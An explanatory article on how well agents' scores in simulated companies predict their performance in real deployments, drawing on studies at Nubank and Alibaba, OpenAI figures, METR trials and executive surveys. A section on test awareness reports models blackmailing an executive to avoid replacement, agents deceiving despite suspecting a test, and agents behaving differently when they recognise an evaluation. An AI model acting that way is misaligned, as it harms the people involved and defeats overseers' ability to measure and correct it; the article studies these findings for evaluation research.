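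| Tasks in the test | Easy | Hard | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 50 | 50 | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| Tasks that A failed once | 5 | 35 | 37.5% | 43.8% |

The entire 22.5-point drop in A's score is a task-mix effect, because each task is as hard as before. A is the better agent for this company, but the filtered test ranks B higher because most of the test's tasks are hard, and B does better on hard tasks.

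Choosing hard tasks lowers agents' scores, while removing vague requests raises them, and a test can do both. GPT-5.5's 44.4% in CompanyBench, for instance, is its score on 64 hard tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the firm's ordinary work the model could do.

For Era by Eon's internal databases, Gruenbaum and colleagues use a milder filter. They run simple programs that deliberately take shortcuts, such as ignoring one of a question's conditions. If such a program still gets the right answer, the question doesn't test what it appears to, and the builders can change the data or replace the question. Like the planted near misses, this removes cases in which a careless agent would still answer correctly, but it doesn't target any particular model's weaknesses.

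Builders who filter tasks by difficulty could let readers reverse the effect by publishing agents' scores on the discarded tasks. In the invented company, A would complete 75% of the 60 discarded tasks on a second attempt. Averaging that figure with the 37.5% on the kept tasks, weighted by the number of tasks in each group, gives the original 60%.

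## Agents measured both in simulation and in real use

Running the same agent in a simulated company and in the real one, on the same kind of work with the same grading, would measure the whole gap better than adding up the separate effects of the simulation's features. Some features raise agents' scores and others lower them, and the existing measurements come from different agents doing different tasks. Several effects have never been measured. The difference between the two scores would include all of these effects, even those nobody has thought of, but would not show which mattered most.

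Agents are rarely measured both in simulation and in real use. Researchers who build a simulated company usually have no real one to test in, and a company that runs an agent has little reason to publish its failure rates. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026), which introduces a simulator of organisations, notes that outsiders often can't see a firm's internal decisions and that its records are incomplete. The τ-bench studies that replaced simulated customers with people come close to measuring real use, but the airline and the shop were still invented.

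OpenAI has made a similar comparison for misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had new models respond in simulated deployments before release. They found that the results gave informative estimates of how often the models misbehaved afterwards. This is encouraging, but a model can behave well and still fail at its work. The closest evidence on whether agents succeed at jobs inside a company comes from a bank.

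### Four versions of Nubank's agent

In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about card deliveries at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. Four versions of it had served real customers. They differed in their instructions, their tools and, in most cases, the model. For each version, the team compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones.

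The simulated customers came from Snowglobe, a program made by Guardrails AI, which employs two of the researchers. Snowglobe uses language models to invent customers, each with a problem, a writing style and a goal. To configure the simulation, the team had 4,000 other real conversations, which a company launching its first agent would not have.

GPT-4.1 mini graded all the conversations with the same five pass-or-fail checks, such as whether the agent had verified the customer's details. Two of the five concern conciseness. The score is the average failure rate across the checks, so lower is better.

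| Version | Model | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Simulated minus real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.1 | 0.408 | 0.331 | −0.077 |
| 2 | GPT-4.1 | 0.437 | 0.556 | +0.119 |
| 3 | GPT-5.1 | 0.363 | 0.338 | −0.025 |
| 4 | GPT-5.2 | 0.297 | 0.303 | +0.006 |

Averaged over the four versions, the failure rate was 0.382 in simulation and 0.376 in real use, but these averages are close only because the errors for individual versions cancel out. They therefore support the level claim less strongly than they appear to. The simulation understated version 1's failure rate by almost eight percentage points and overstated version 2's by almost twelve. Nubank couldn't have corrected its simulated scores by a fixed amount, even for successive versions of one agent.

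These differences combine the effects of the environment and the task mix, since the simulated customers made different requests from the real ones. The score is also not a success rate, because an agent could solve a customer's problem and still fail a check for being wordy.

### What four versions can establish

For the ranking claim, Alcobaça and colleagues report Kendall's τ, which compares the agents two at a time. Let C be the number of pairs that the simulation puts in the right order and D the number it puts in the wrong order. Then

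τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D).

Four versions make six pairs. The simulation got five right and one wrong, so τ is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67.

The simulation ranked one pair incorrectly, versions 1 and 3. With real customers, version 3 failed 4.5 points less often. In simulation, the two were less than a point apart, with version 1 slightly ahead. A developer who relied on the simulation would have seen no benefit in upgrading from version 1 to version 3.

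The simulation could easily have ordered five of the six pairs correctly by luck. Four versions can be ranked in 24 ways. One of these rankings matches the real order exactly, and three others have a single pair the wrong way round, so a random ranking would do at least as well as the simulation 4 times in 24, or 17% of the time.

The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, was 0.74 on a scale from −1 to 1. Alcobaça and colleagues call this high, but with only four points, the standard 95% interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with anything from a strongly negative relationship to an almost perfect positive one. Narrowing this interval much would require testing more versions, because simulating more conversations would only make each score more precise.

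The study gives better evidence about the best and worst versions. The team repeatedly resampled the conversations to see how much the ranking depended on the particular sample. Version 4, which did best with real customers, came first in 97% of the resamples of simulated conversations, and version 2, which did worst, came last in all of them.

They also built a simpler simulator, in which GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer and made up the tools' responses. It ranked version 4 last, and its τ was −0.33. So two simulators of the same customers can rank different versions first, and a company would need real conversations to know which simulator to trust.

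### Longer messages and imitation tools

The simulated customers wrote far more than the real ones. Half of the real customers wrote 19 words or fewer in the whole conversation, while the simulated median was 111. The simulated conversations also lasted longer, with a median of six customer messages compared with three in the real ones, even though Snowglobe capped them at eight.

Seven of the bank's experts read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations with version 4 and tried to tell them apart. They correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones, or 77% overall, compared with about 50% from guessing. Even so, version 4's simulated and real scores were less than a point apart, the smallest gap of any version. In this case, the simulation gave an accurate score even though experts could usually recognize it.

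Snowglobe also simulated the bank's systems. When the agent called a tool that reads or changes a customer's records, a language model generated a plausible response, and nothing reached the real database. The agent could still consult read-only sources such as help articles. The simulation could show whether the agent requested an address change with the right details, but not whether the address would have changed. A real system might be slow or reject the request. It might also return "success" and reverse the change later, as the purchasing system did with the supplier account. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test any of this, so their results provide little evidence about the effects of legacy systems or hidden automation.

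### Live trials after simulated screening

Nubank uses the simulator mainly to screen many candidate agents. Only the promising ones go on to a live trial, where some customers get the candidate and others get the existing agent. Screening requires less of a simulation than the level claim does, because the simulation has to catch the bad candidates and the live trial can measure the rest.

One trial involved Card Management, a new agent that handles a wider range of card requests. In simulation, the team compared how often five versions unnecessarily transferred customers to human staff. The fifth version did so in 16.0% of conversations, the first in 22.4%, and the others in 28.8% to 34.0%. In the live trial that followed, the self-service rate, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human, was 4.90 percentage points higher with Card Management than with the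 old card delivery agent. Customers also rated the new agent much more highly.

This result doesn't validate the simulator. The simulation predicted that the fifth version of Card Management would beat the first, but the live trial compared Card Management with the old agent. Even the first version might have beaten the old agent, because it could handle more requests. The paper's abstract credits the improvement in ratings to "simulation-guided iteration", but the trial can't separate the effect of that iteration from the effect of the rest of the redesign. To test the prediction, Nubank would have had to run the first and fifth versions side by side with real customers.

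A later trial comes closer to testing how simulated results compare with real use. The team wanted to replace GPT-5.2, the model behind Card Management, with one whose weights are public. It tried 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations and chose Qwen3.5-122B with reasoning switched on.

| Simulated failures | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the right details from the customer | 3.6% | 0.4% |
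| Reissuing cards correctly | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Looking up information | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

The team revised the prompt to reduce failures in looking up information, and Qwen then went live. Its self-service rate was 8.82 points higher than GPT-5.2's (95% interval 7.95 to 9.69), and customer satisfaction did not clearly change.

Here the job stayed the same and the candidate that passed the screen did well, which is some evidence that the screen works. But this is only one success, and the team reports no live trial of a configuration it rejected, so we don't know how many of those would have done as well. If half of them would also have raised self-service, a candidate picked at random would have had an even chance of the same success. The simulation also did not forecast the size of the gain, and its four checks gave conflicting results.

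A company could test its screen by sending a random sample of rejected candidates to a few customers. It may not want to, because those customers would get poor candidates if the screen was right.

Screening is more clearly useful for catching plain faults, which doesn't require lifelike customers. It exposed failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software for reading tool calls. The team also produced a new version every 4.4 days on average with the simulator, compared with 21.2 days for the earlier agent, though other changes between the two projects may explain part of the difference.

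### Forecasts for simulated and real organisations

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) compares rankings of 12 models instead of four, but the models forecast the effects of changes and do not carry them out. The changes, such as cutting two staff or adding an AI voice agent, are to the contact centres of 14 invented banks. The simulator uses a real bank's call records from 1999 to reproduce how calls arrive, queue and get answered. It matched the overall results in that bank's later records and in those of a US bank. The records are too old to include AI tools, so the simulator bases the tools' effects on published ranges and assumptions.

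The same models then forecast the effects of 33 changes that real organisations had made. Sixteen involved software teams adopting AI coding tools, eleven were changes at contact centres, and six were randomised trials in workplaces. To stop the models from reproducing outcomes from their training data, Siddiqui and Perera disguised the organisations and excluded a model from forecasting any change whose outcome it seemed to have been trained on.

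The two rankings agreed closely. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.92. In 89% of pairs of models, the one that ranked higher in the simulated banks was also the better forecaster of real changes. Ranking the models by price identified the better forecaster in 67% of pairs.

This supports the ranking claim better than Nubank's four versions do, especially as two thirds of the real changes were unrelated to contact centres. However, the interval does not include uncertainty in the simulated scores, and the models' scores on the real changes were close enough that the differences might be due to chance (p = 0.07).

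Siddiqui and Perera caution that the same models may have led both rankings because they judged their own uncertainty well, even if their estimates of the effects were no better. Each forecast includes a range that should contain the true effect 80% of the time, and the scoring penalises ranges that are too wide or that miss the true effect. Consistent with this explanation, models whose ranges often contained the outcome in simulation tended to do the same on the real changes, with a correlation of 0.78.

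The study can't test the level claim, because it scores the two sets of forecasts on different scales. Good forecasting also doesn't guarantee good work. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 forecast about equally well, but when the models chose their own plans for the simulated banks, GPT-6 Luna's were worth 0.7% of the centre's costs and Claude Haiku 5.5's were worth at least 5%.

### Simulations built from real attempts

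*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) began with a real attempt and built the simulation afterwards. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol managed two paid workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts. It had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to make as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it made two. Early on, it bought only one of the five suitable stands in a shop, and it never obtained another.

In the simulation, a second copy of GPT-6.1 Sol plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city, guided by the real chats. At first, it made the world too easy. One agent built lamps by taping light strips inside cardboard tubes. It had never tested the design, but every lamp worked. Ahmed and Khalil therefore counted the setbacks in the real chats, such as sold-out shops and late rides, and had the simulation produce them at the same rates.

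The simulated task covers only two shifts. Each agent tried it with and without a one-page hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them.

| Agent | Lamps without the hint | Lamps with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

Sol's 1.0 lamp in simulation can't be fairly compared with the two lamps it made in real use, because the real attempt lasted five shifts and Sol was set to reason for longer. Sol had finished no lamps after two real shifts, but that isn't a fair comparison either, because it was planning for five. There was only one real attempt, so it is unknown how much the real result would vary.

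Sol repeated its real mistakes in 9 of 15 simulated attempts without the hint, turning down suitable stands or buying too few. Ahmed and Khalil concede that the simulation's design partly explains the resemblance, because they made stands scarce and knew how the real attempt had failed. Some setbacks were more or less frequent in simulation than in reality. All 44 long simulated rides ran late, compared with four of six in Cairo. The simulated technicians who wired the lamps kept all 20 of their promised times, whereas real technicians had missed three of five.

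Small errors like these can add up over a long task. Suppose the task has H steps. At step t, let ε_t be the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of anything that could happen next, averaged over the situations the agent reaches in the real world. If J_real and J_sim are the expected numbers of lamps and R_max is the most the budget could buy, Ahmed and Khalil prove that

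|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max × (ε_0 + ε_1 + … + ε_(H−1)).

As an invented example, suppose R_max is 12 and there are 100 steps. If the error is 0.1% at every step, the simulated score is guaranteed to be within 1.2 lamps of the real one. If the error is 1%, the limit rises to 12 lamps, which guarantees nothing. The true difference may be much smaller than the limit, and Ahmed and Khalil do not estimate the errors in Memphis.

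The formula also shows that a simulation can be accurate for one agent and not for another, because only the situations an agent reaches count. Opus more often dealt with shops the real workers had never visited, so more of its score depends on guesses about Cairo. Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that nothing yet shows whether success in Memphis would carry over to managing real people.

A test that asks an agent for only one step can do without a simulated environment. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its test cases from 252,557 recorded sessions of agents doing real coding and office work. Each case is a moment when the agent was about to do something undesirable, such as rerun a failed job without reading the error log. The model being tested receives everything up to that moment and writes the next turn, and a panel of three models grades that turn. Nine models passed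 an average of 26.7% of 4,125 cases.

That figure is well below most scores in simulated companies, but it doesn't show that those scores are inflated, because Min and colleagues chose moments at which an agent had already gone wrong, much as some builders keep only the tasks that models fail. The grading is also strict. Only 38.1% of the failed responses repeated the bad behaviour, and most of the others avoided it but didn't handle the situation well enough to pass. A single turn also can't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake and recovered.

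Models passed 67.9% of the time when they had to write a valid tool call, but only 8.1% when they had to check something before going ahead. Grading only a simulated company's final records could miss a skipped check, because skipping one often does no harm.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can tell it is in a simulation may behave differently than it does in real use, so its scores in the two settings could differ even if the simulation copied the company's tasks perfectly.

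This concern became prominent with *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., Anthropic, 2025), in which some models with access to an invented company's email blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Critics called the company contrived because a small set of emails revealed both the plan to replace the model and the executive's secret. If the set-up was obviously artificial, the models might have been role-playing.

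Taraz and colleagues found that some models showed substantial awareness of being tested in Trilemma, the 2026 simulation in which two agents try to keep their employees from working with Bob, but that this awareness did not suppress their deception. The result weakens the idea that agents behave well whenever they suspect a test, but it comes from one scenario. The researchers also did not control which agents became suspicious, as they could have by adding or removing clues. Because the result concerns honesty, it does not show whether suspicion affects how well agents do ordinary office work.

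*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes between an agent thinking that the services it uses are simulated and realising that someone is testing its conduct. If an agent behaves well because it realises it is being tested, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves. An agent that thinks only that the services are fake might become careless, because nobody could get hurt. Most of the models in the study considered, in a majority of their runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated. Many runs contained both statements that the services were real and statements that they were simulated, so researchers can't simply sort agents by whether they believed the services were real.

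Agents can also mistake real use for a test. Taraz and colleagues cite an incident report from the same institute in which agents acting on the real internet repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that the people they encountered were real.

Simulated companies often contain signs that they are not real. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) blocks every change an agent tries to make to its generated companies. In most tasks the agent gets an error message describing the environment as read-only, which would be odd in a working business. In a few tasks the software falsely reports that the change succeeded, so that the researchers can see whether agents then behave differently. They do not report those results separately.

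Starting from real records seems to make a test harder to recognise. The rate at which models showed signs of thinking they were being tested was much closer to the rate in real use in Williams and colleagues' simulated deployments than in traditional tests. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) applies the same idea to agents by continuing real sessions, then asking a judge to tell the continuations from other real sessions.

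Nubank's experts could often tell simulated customers from real ones, and the agent may have been able to as well. Alcobaça and colleagues do not report whether the agent ever suspected it was being tested, so they can't rule out that suspicion caused some of the differences between its simulated and real scores.

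## What companies that run agents report

Nubank compared its new agents with old ones on real customers and published the results. Most companies that use agents publish much less, such as a completion rate, a survey answer or a success story. This evidence comes from real work, so it reflects obstacles that simulations leave out. But companies choose which work to give an agent, and they often narrow the job and prepare for it.

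An invented example shows how much that choice can matter.

| Kind of task | Success in simulation | Success in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 90% |
| Difficult | 40% | 25% |

An agent could score 67.5% in a simulation where half the tasks are routine, while a company that gives it only routine tasks reports a success rate of 90%. This could happen even if the simulation made both routine and non-routine tasks too easy. A high success rate in production therefore doesn't refute the claim that simulations inflate scores. Failed projects don't prove the claim either, because a company may drop an agent that works well but costs too much.

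### Short runs and human checks

*Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed account of how deployed agents work. Between April and November 2025, they surveyed 306 people who build agents and kept the 86 responses about systems in production or in pilots. They also interviewed 20 teams. Every survey question was optional, so the number of responses behind each figure varies.

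| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| People evaluate the agent's work | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| The team has no benchmark set | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

The 74% is the share of teams that use human evaluation. Pan and colleagues describe these teams as relying primarily on it, but respondents could choose several methods, and 52% chose evaluation by a language model. The share that relies mainly on human evaluation may therefore be smaller. With only 31 responses, the 74% figure also has a margin of error of about 15 points.

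Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set (a collection of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring. The other five built their own. Most of these teams therefore had no test score to compare with their agent's performance in use, which may help explain why such comparisons are rare.

Stopping after ten steps limits how many errors can accumulate. If an agent has an independent 98% chance of getting each step right, it has an 82% chance of completing ten steps without an error and a 58% chance of completing 27. The best agent in the 2025 results for TheAgentCompany took an average of 27 steps per task, with no person checking its work as it went. The two studies may count steps differently, but the deployed agents seem to have had fewer chances to make errors.

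The teams restricted their agents in other ways too. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers set out the sequence of work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. Another agent investigates system failures and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the live system.

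Five teams said that connecting to legacy systems while meeting security and compliance rules had limited what their agents could do or where the agents could be deployed. This supports the view that simulations leave out something important. But companies never give agents the work that these limits rule out, so the difficulty doesn't lower the agents' success rate on the work they do get.

Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own contacts and warn against treating their percentages as estimates for all deployed agents. Companies may also allow longer runs now that models have improved.

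### A randomised trial at Alibaba

A randomised trial can separate an agent's effect from the effect of how a company chose which staff or customers would use it, but few companies run one. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that companies willing to run such trials tend to be large and well resourced.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an agent that answered customers with standard problems, while the others handled all their chats themselves. Only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats were eligible for the agent.

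Eligible chats became 16.8% shorter when workers had the agent, and customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within a week did not clearly change. With workers' help, the agent therefore seems to have resolved problems about as well as workers did alone, but customers liked the service less.

Workers could take over a chat at any time, and software alerted them when a chat was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer was getting frustrated. Wang and colleagues compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that people had handled from start to finish.

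| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

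Only 5.8% of all chats were eligible for the agent, and it finished 35% of those alone, or about 2% of a typical worker's chats. Knowing that Alibaba had an autonomous agent in production is therefore little help in predicting how the agent would do on the other 94%.

The table also shows that when people took over technical problems, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat, although the chats took longer. Human help worked much less well once customers were frustrated. Workers then replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Designers who added helpful colleagues to a simulated company would therefore have to decide when those colleagues notice a problem, as well as how often they help.

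The comparisons in the table are weaker evidence than the overall results because Alibaba did not randomise which chats went wrong. Wang and colleagues matched chats on 12 characteristics, but the chats the agent failed to handle may have been harder from the start, and a person might have struggled with them too. The agent also dates from 2024, and a current one would probably need less help.

Workers with the agent also had more time for their other chats, which became 1.8% shorter and were rated 0.09 points higher. A test that scores only the agent's own tasks would not measure this benefit. In another Alibaba experiment, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an AI assistant for service staff improved their interactions with customers but did not resolve more problems, and it disrupted the work of the best performers.

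### OpenAI's own agents

OpenAI gives its agents much longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the agents are speeding up the company's AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
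| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents at OpenAI succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. Suppose researchers delegate only those two kinds of work, and monitoring grows from a hypothetical 10% of tasks to a hypothetical 40%. The overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. The rise could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers delegated harder tasks as the agents got better.

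These estimates count only unaided work. The Rundown AI noted that in OpenAI's September report, people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The report's success charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and leaving them out would raise the success rate if more of them were failures than successes.

An AI laboratory is not a typical enterprise. OpenAI makes the models its agents run on, so it can change the model or its scaffold when an agent fails, and its staff know a lot about using agents. Much of their work is code, which they can run and test. They also use agents on a scale that few companies could afford. The median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and the 90th-percentile researcher's was worth $23,000. OpenAI also sells agents, so it has an interest in publishing good results.

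But OpenAI's research may be harder than most office work. In interviews covered in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". An agent at an insurer might therefore complete more or less than 46% of tasks of the same length.

Rates from other laboratories aren't directly comparable. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure is a share of work, not a success rate.

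### Trials with programmers

Several controlled studies have tested programmers, but most measure how much AI tools help people rather than how often an agent succeeds alone. In the best known, METR's 2025 trial, sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

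That result is now out of date, because the tools date from February to June 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

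METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore left out some of the work that AI does best, which is the work companies give their agents.

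*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a 20% speed-up, using assumptions chosen to favour a high estimate.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but a smaller increase in the value of their work, of 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts the size of these gains, partly because earlier research found gaps between perceived and measured productivity. Its own staff, who knew of that research, gave lower estimates than any other group.

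Larger studies also find varying benefits. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites three randomised field experiments with 4,867 developers, who completed 26% more tasks with AI assistance. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) finds that autonomous agents noticeably sped up only projects that hadn't used AI tools before. In all the projects, the agents made the code more complex and led to more warnings from automatic checks.

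These studies show that neither benchmark scores nor users' impressions can replace measuring results at work. None of them ran the same agents in a simulated company, so they can't show how far simulated scores are from real ones.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In an August 2025 *Fortune* article on *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's NANDA initiative, Estrada (2025) wrote that about 5% of AI pilot programmes achieved rapid revenue growth, while the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. This finding has often been cited since as a failure rate. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy*, for example, cites a "95 percent enterprise pilot failure rate".

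The NANDA team collected interviews, survey answers and public information about AI projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. It did not measure how often AI systems completed their tasks. It estimated that 60% of organisations had evaluated a custom or task-specific AI tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. A tool counted as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit.

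On those numbers, the 95% includes the four fifths of organisations that never ran a pilot. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded, which is still a low rate but five times the 5% implied by the headline.

Success also depended on what people had noticed, and a company may not have noticed a modest gain or measured it yet. The sample of companies was not random. NANDA works on infrastructure for AI agents, so it has an interest in finding that existing tools fall short. Even if the 95% figure were exact, it would be weak evidence about simulated companies, because many of the tools were not agents and a project can fail commercially even when its software works.

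### What executives report

Surveys of executives produce very different figures, largely because they count different things.

*Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) describes a survey of 2,005 executives in 17 industries by Genpact, which helps other companies introduce AI. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) both come from consultancies.

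| Source | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NANDA | An organisation has a custom AI tool in successful use | 5% |
| ISG | An AI initiative achieves the expected return on growth | 25% |
| Genpact | An AI initiative delivers its expected business value | 49% |
| McKinsey | A respondent says AI has raised their own productivity | 80% |

All four could be roughly right at once. An employee may write reports faster without the company earning more, and an initiative with modest aims can meet expectations without increasing revenue.

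In Genpact's survey, 79% of executives said their organisations had agents in production. But 27% used them only in isolated cases, and just 20% used them broadly and consistently across several functions. Some executives may have counted chatbots that assist individual employees as agents.

The 49% figure also depends on what executives expected and how they judged the results. Only 15% said they had fully connected their AI investments to specific effects on profit and loss, so many of the others were probably estimating. Genpact did not verify the answers independently. It sells the kind of reorganisation that its survey suggests companies need, and it sponsored a *Newsweek* webinar that the article advertises.

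### Preparing the company

The inflation argument holds only if nothing in a real deployment makes up for the difficulties a simulation leaves out. Companies that succeed with agents often describe years of work that made up for such difficulties. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) gives several examples. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years consolidating customer records and replacing fragmented systems before it launched an agent to help fans. HEMA, a Dutch retailer, had for years maintained a catalogue of its systems, their APIs and the teams responsible for them, and its assistant now uses that catalogue.

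Some companies already had the documents their agents needed. Mills describes a life sciences company whose agent uses about 10,000 existing procedures to help scientists design experiments. The scientists also helped build and train the agent. At Alibaba, workers had decision trees for common problems, and the company used the same procedures for the agent's chats.

A tidy simulated company may therefore be a reasonable model of Tottenham after those two years of preparation, but a poor one before. A business that skips such preparation is less likely to match a simulated score. AI may make the preparation faster, however. According to Lorica, the company Lovelace reports cutting some data preparation projects from months to days.

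Other companies keep people responsible for the result. At the utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, but engineers check the results and decide what to do. When DBS Bank prepares a credit memo, 70 to 80 specialised agents may contribute in sequence, but its staff are responsible for the final analysis. Lyft instead sends sensitive problems such as fraud to people, and it does not prescribe each step its agents take.

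These examples show what successful companies did, but not how much each measure helped. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. Companies that cleaned up their data and still failed have little reason to announce it. Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) studied 51 enterprise cases for *Enterprise AI Playbook*, aiming to document uses of AI that had delivered business value. Such cases can suggest good practices, but only a comparison with companies that failed could show whether those practices led to success.

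*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) looks for such an effect in software. It finds that projects with written configuration files for coding agents tend to see a smaller decline in quality after adopting the agents. Well-run projects may be more likely to write such files, so this link doesn't prove that the files caused the difference.

### Good work that earns nothing

An agent can do its job well and still leave a company no better off. Suppose paying a supplier takes ten days: four for purchasing to raise the order, four for someone to confirm the goods have arrived, and two for finance to check the documents. An agent that does the last step perfectly in a minute shortens the process to eight days. The agent also frees some of the finance department's time, but the company saves money only if it cuts staff costs or uses that time well.

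In Genpact's survey, 77% of executives said they had a plan for using the time that AI saved, but 46% had difficulty doing so. Executives named this difficulty more often than any other obstacle to measurable gains.

Wood Mackenzie, a research company, found that 88% of its AI proofs of concept had never reached widespread deployment, according to Lorica. Some of the agents may have been unreliable, and others may have worked but been too expensive or too hard to maintain. To tell these cases apart, a company would have to record whether each piece of work was correct, whether anyone used it, and what it cost.

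Better evidence comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Successive tools, up to autonomous agents, cumulatively increased commits, the individual changes that developers save, by 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

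Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still have to do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, let A be the AI's effort and H the human effort, both starting at 1. If the two matter equally at the start (an invented assumption), a standard formula for output is

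(0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If people do the same amount of work, doubling AI effort (A) raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. An agent could therefore improve greatly, both in simulation and at work, with little effect on what the company sells.

Conversely, an agent that often needs help may still save time. Alibaba's agent finished barely a third of its chats alone, yet chats eligible for the agent were 16.8% shorter on average, including the time people spent on those it didn't finish.
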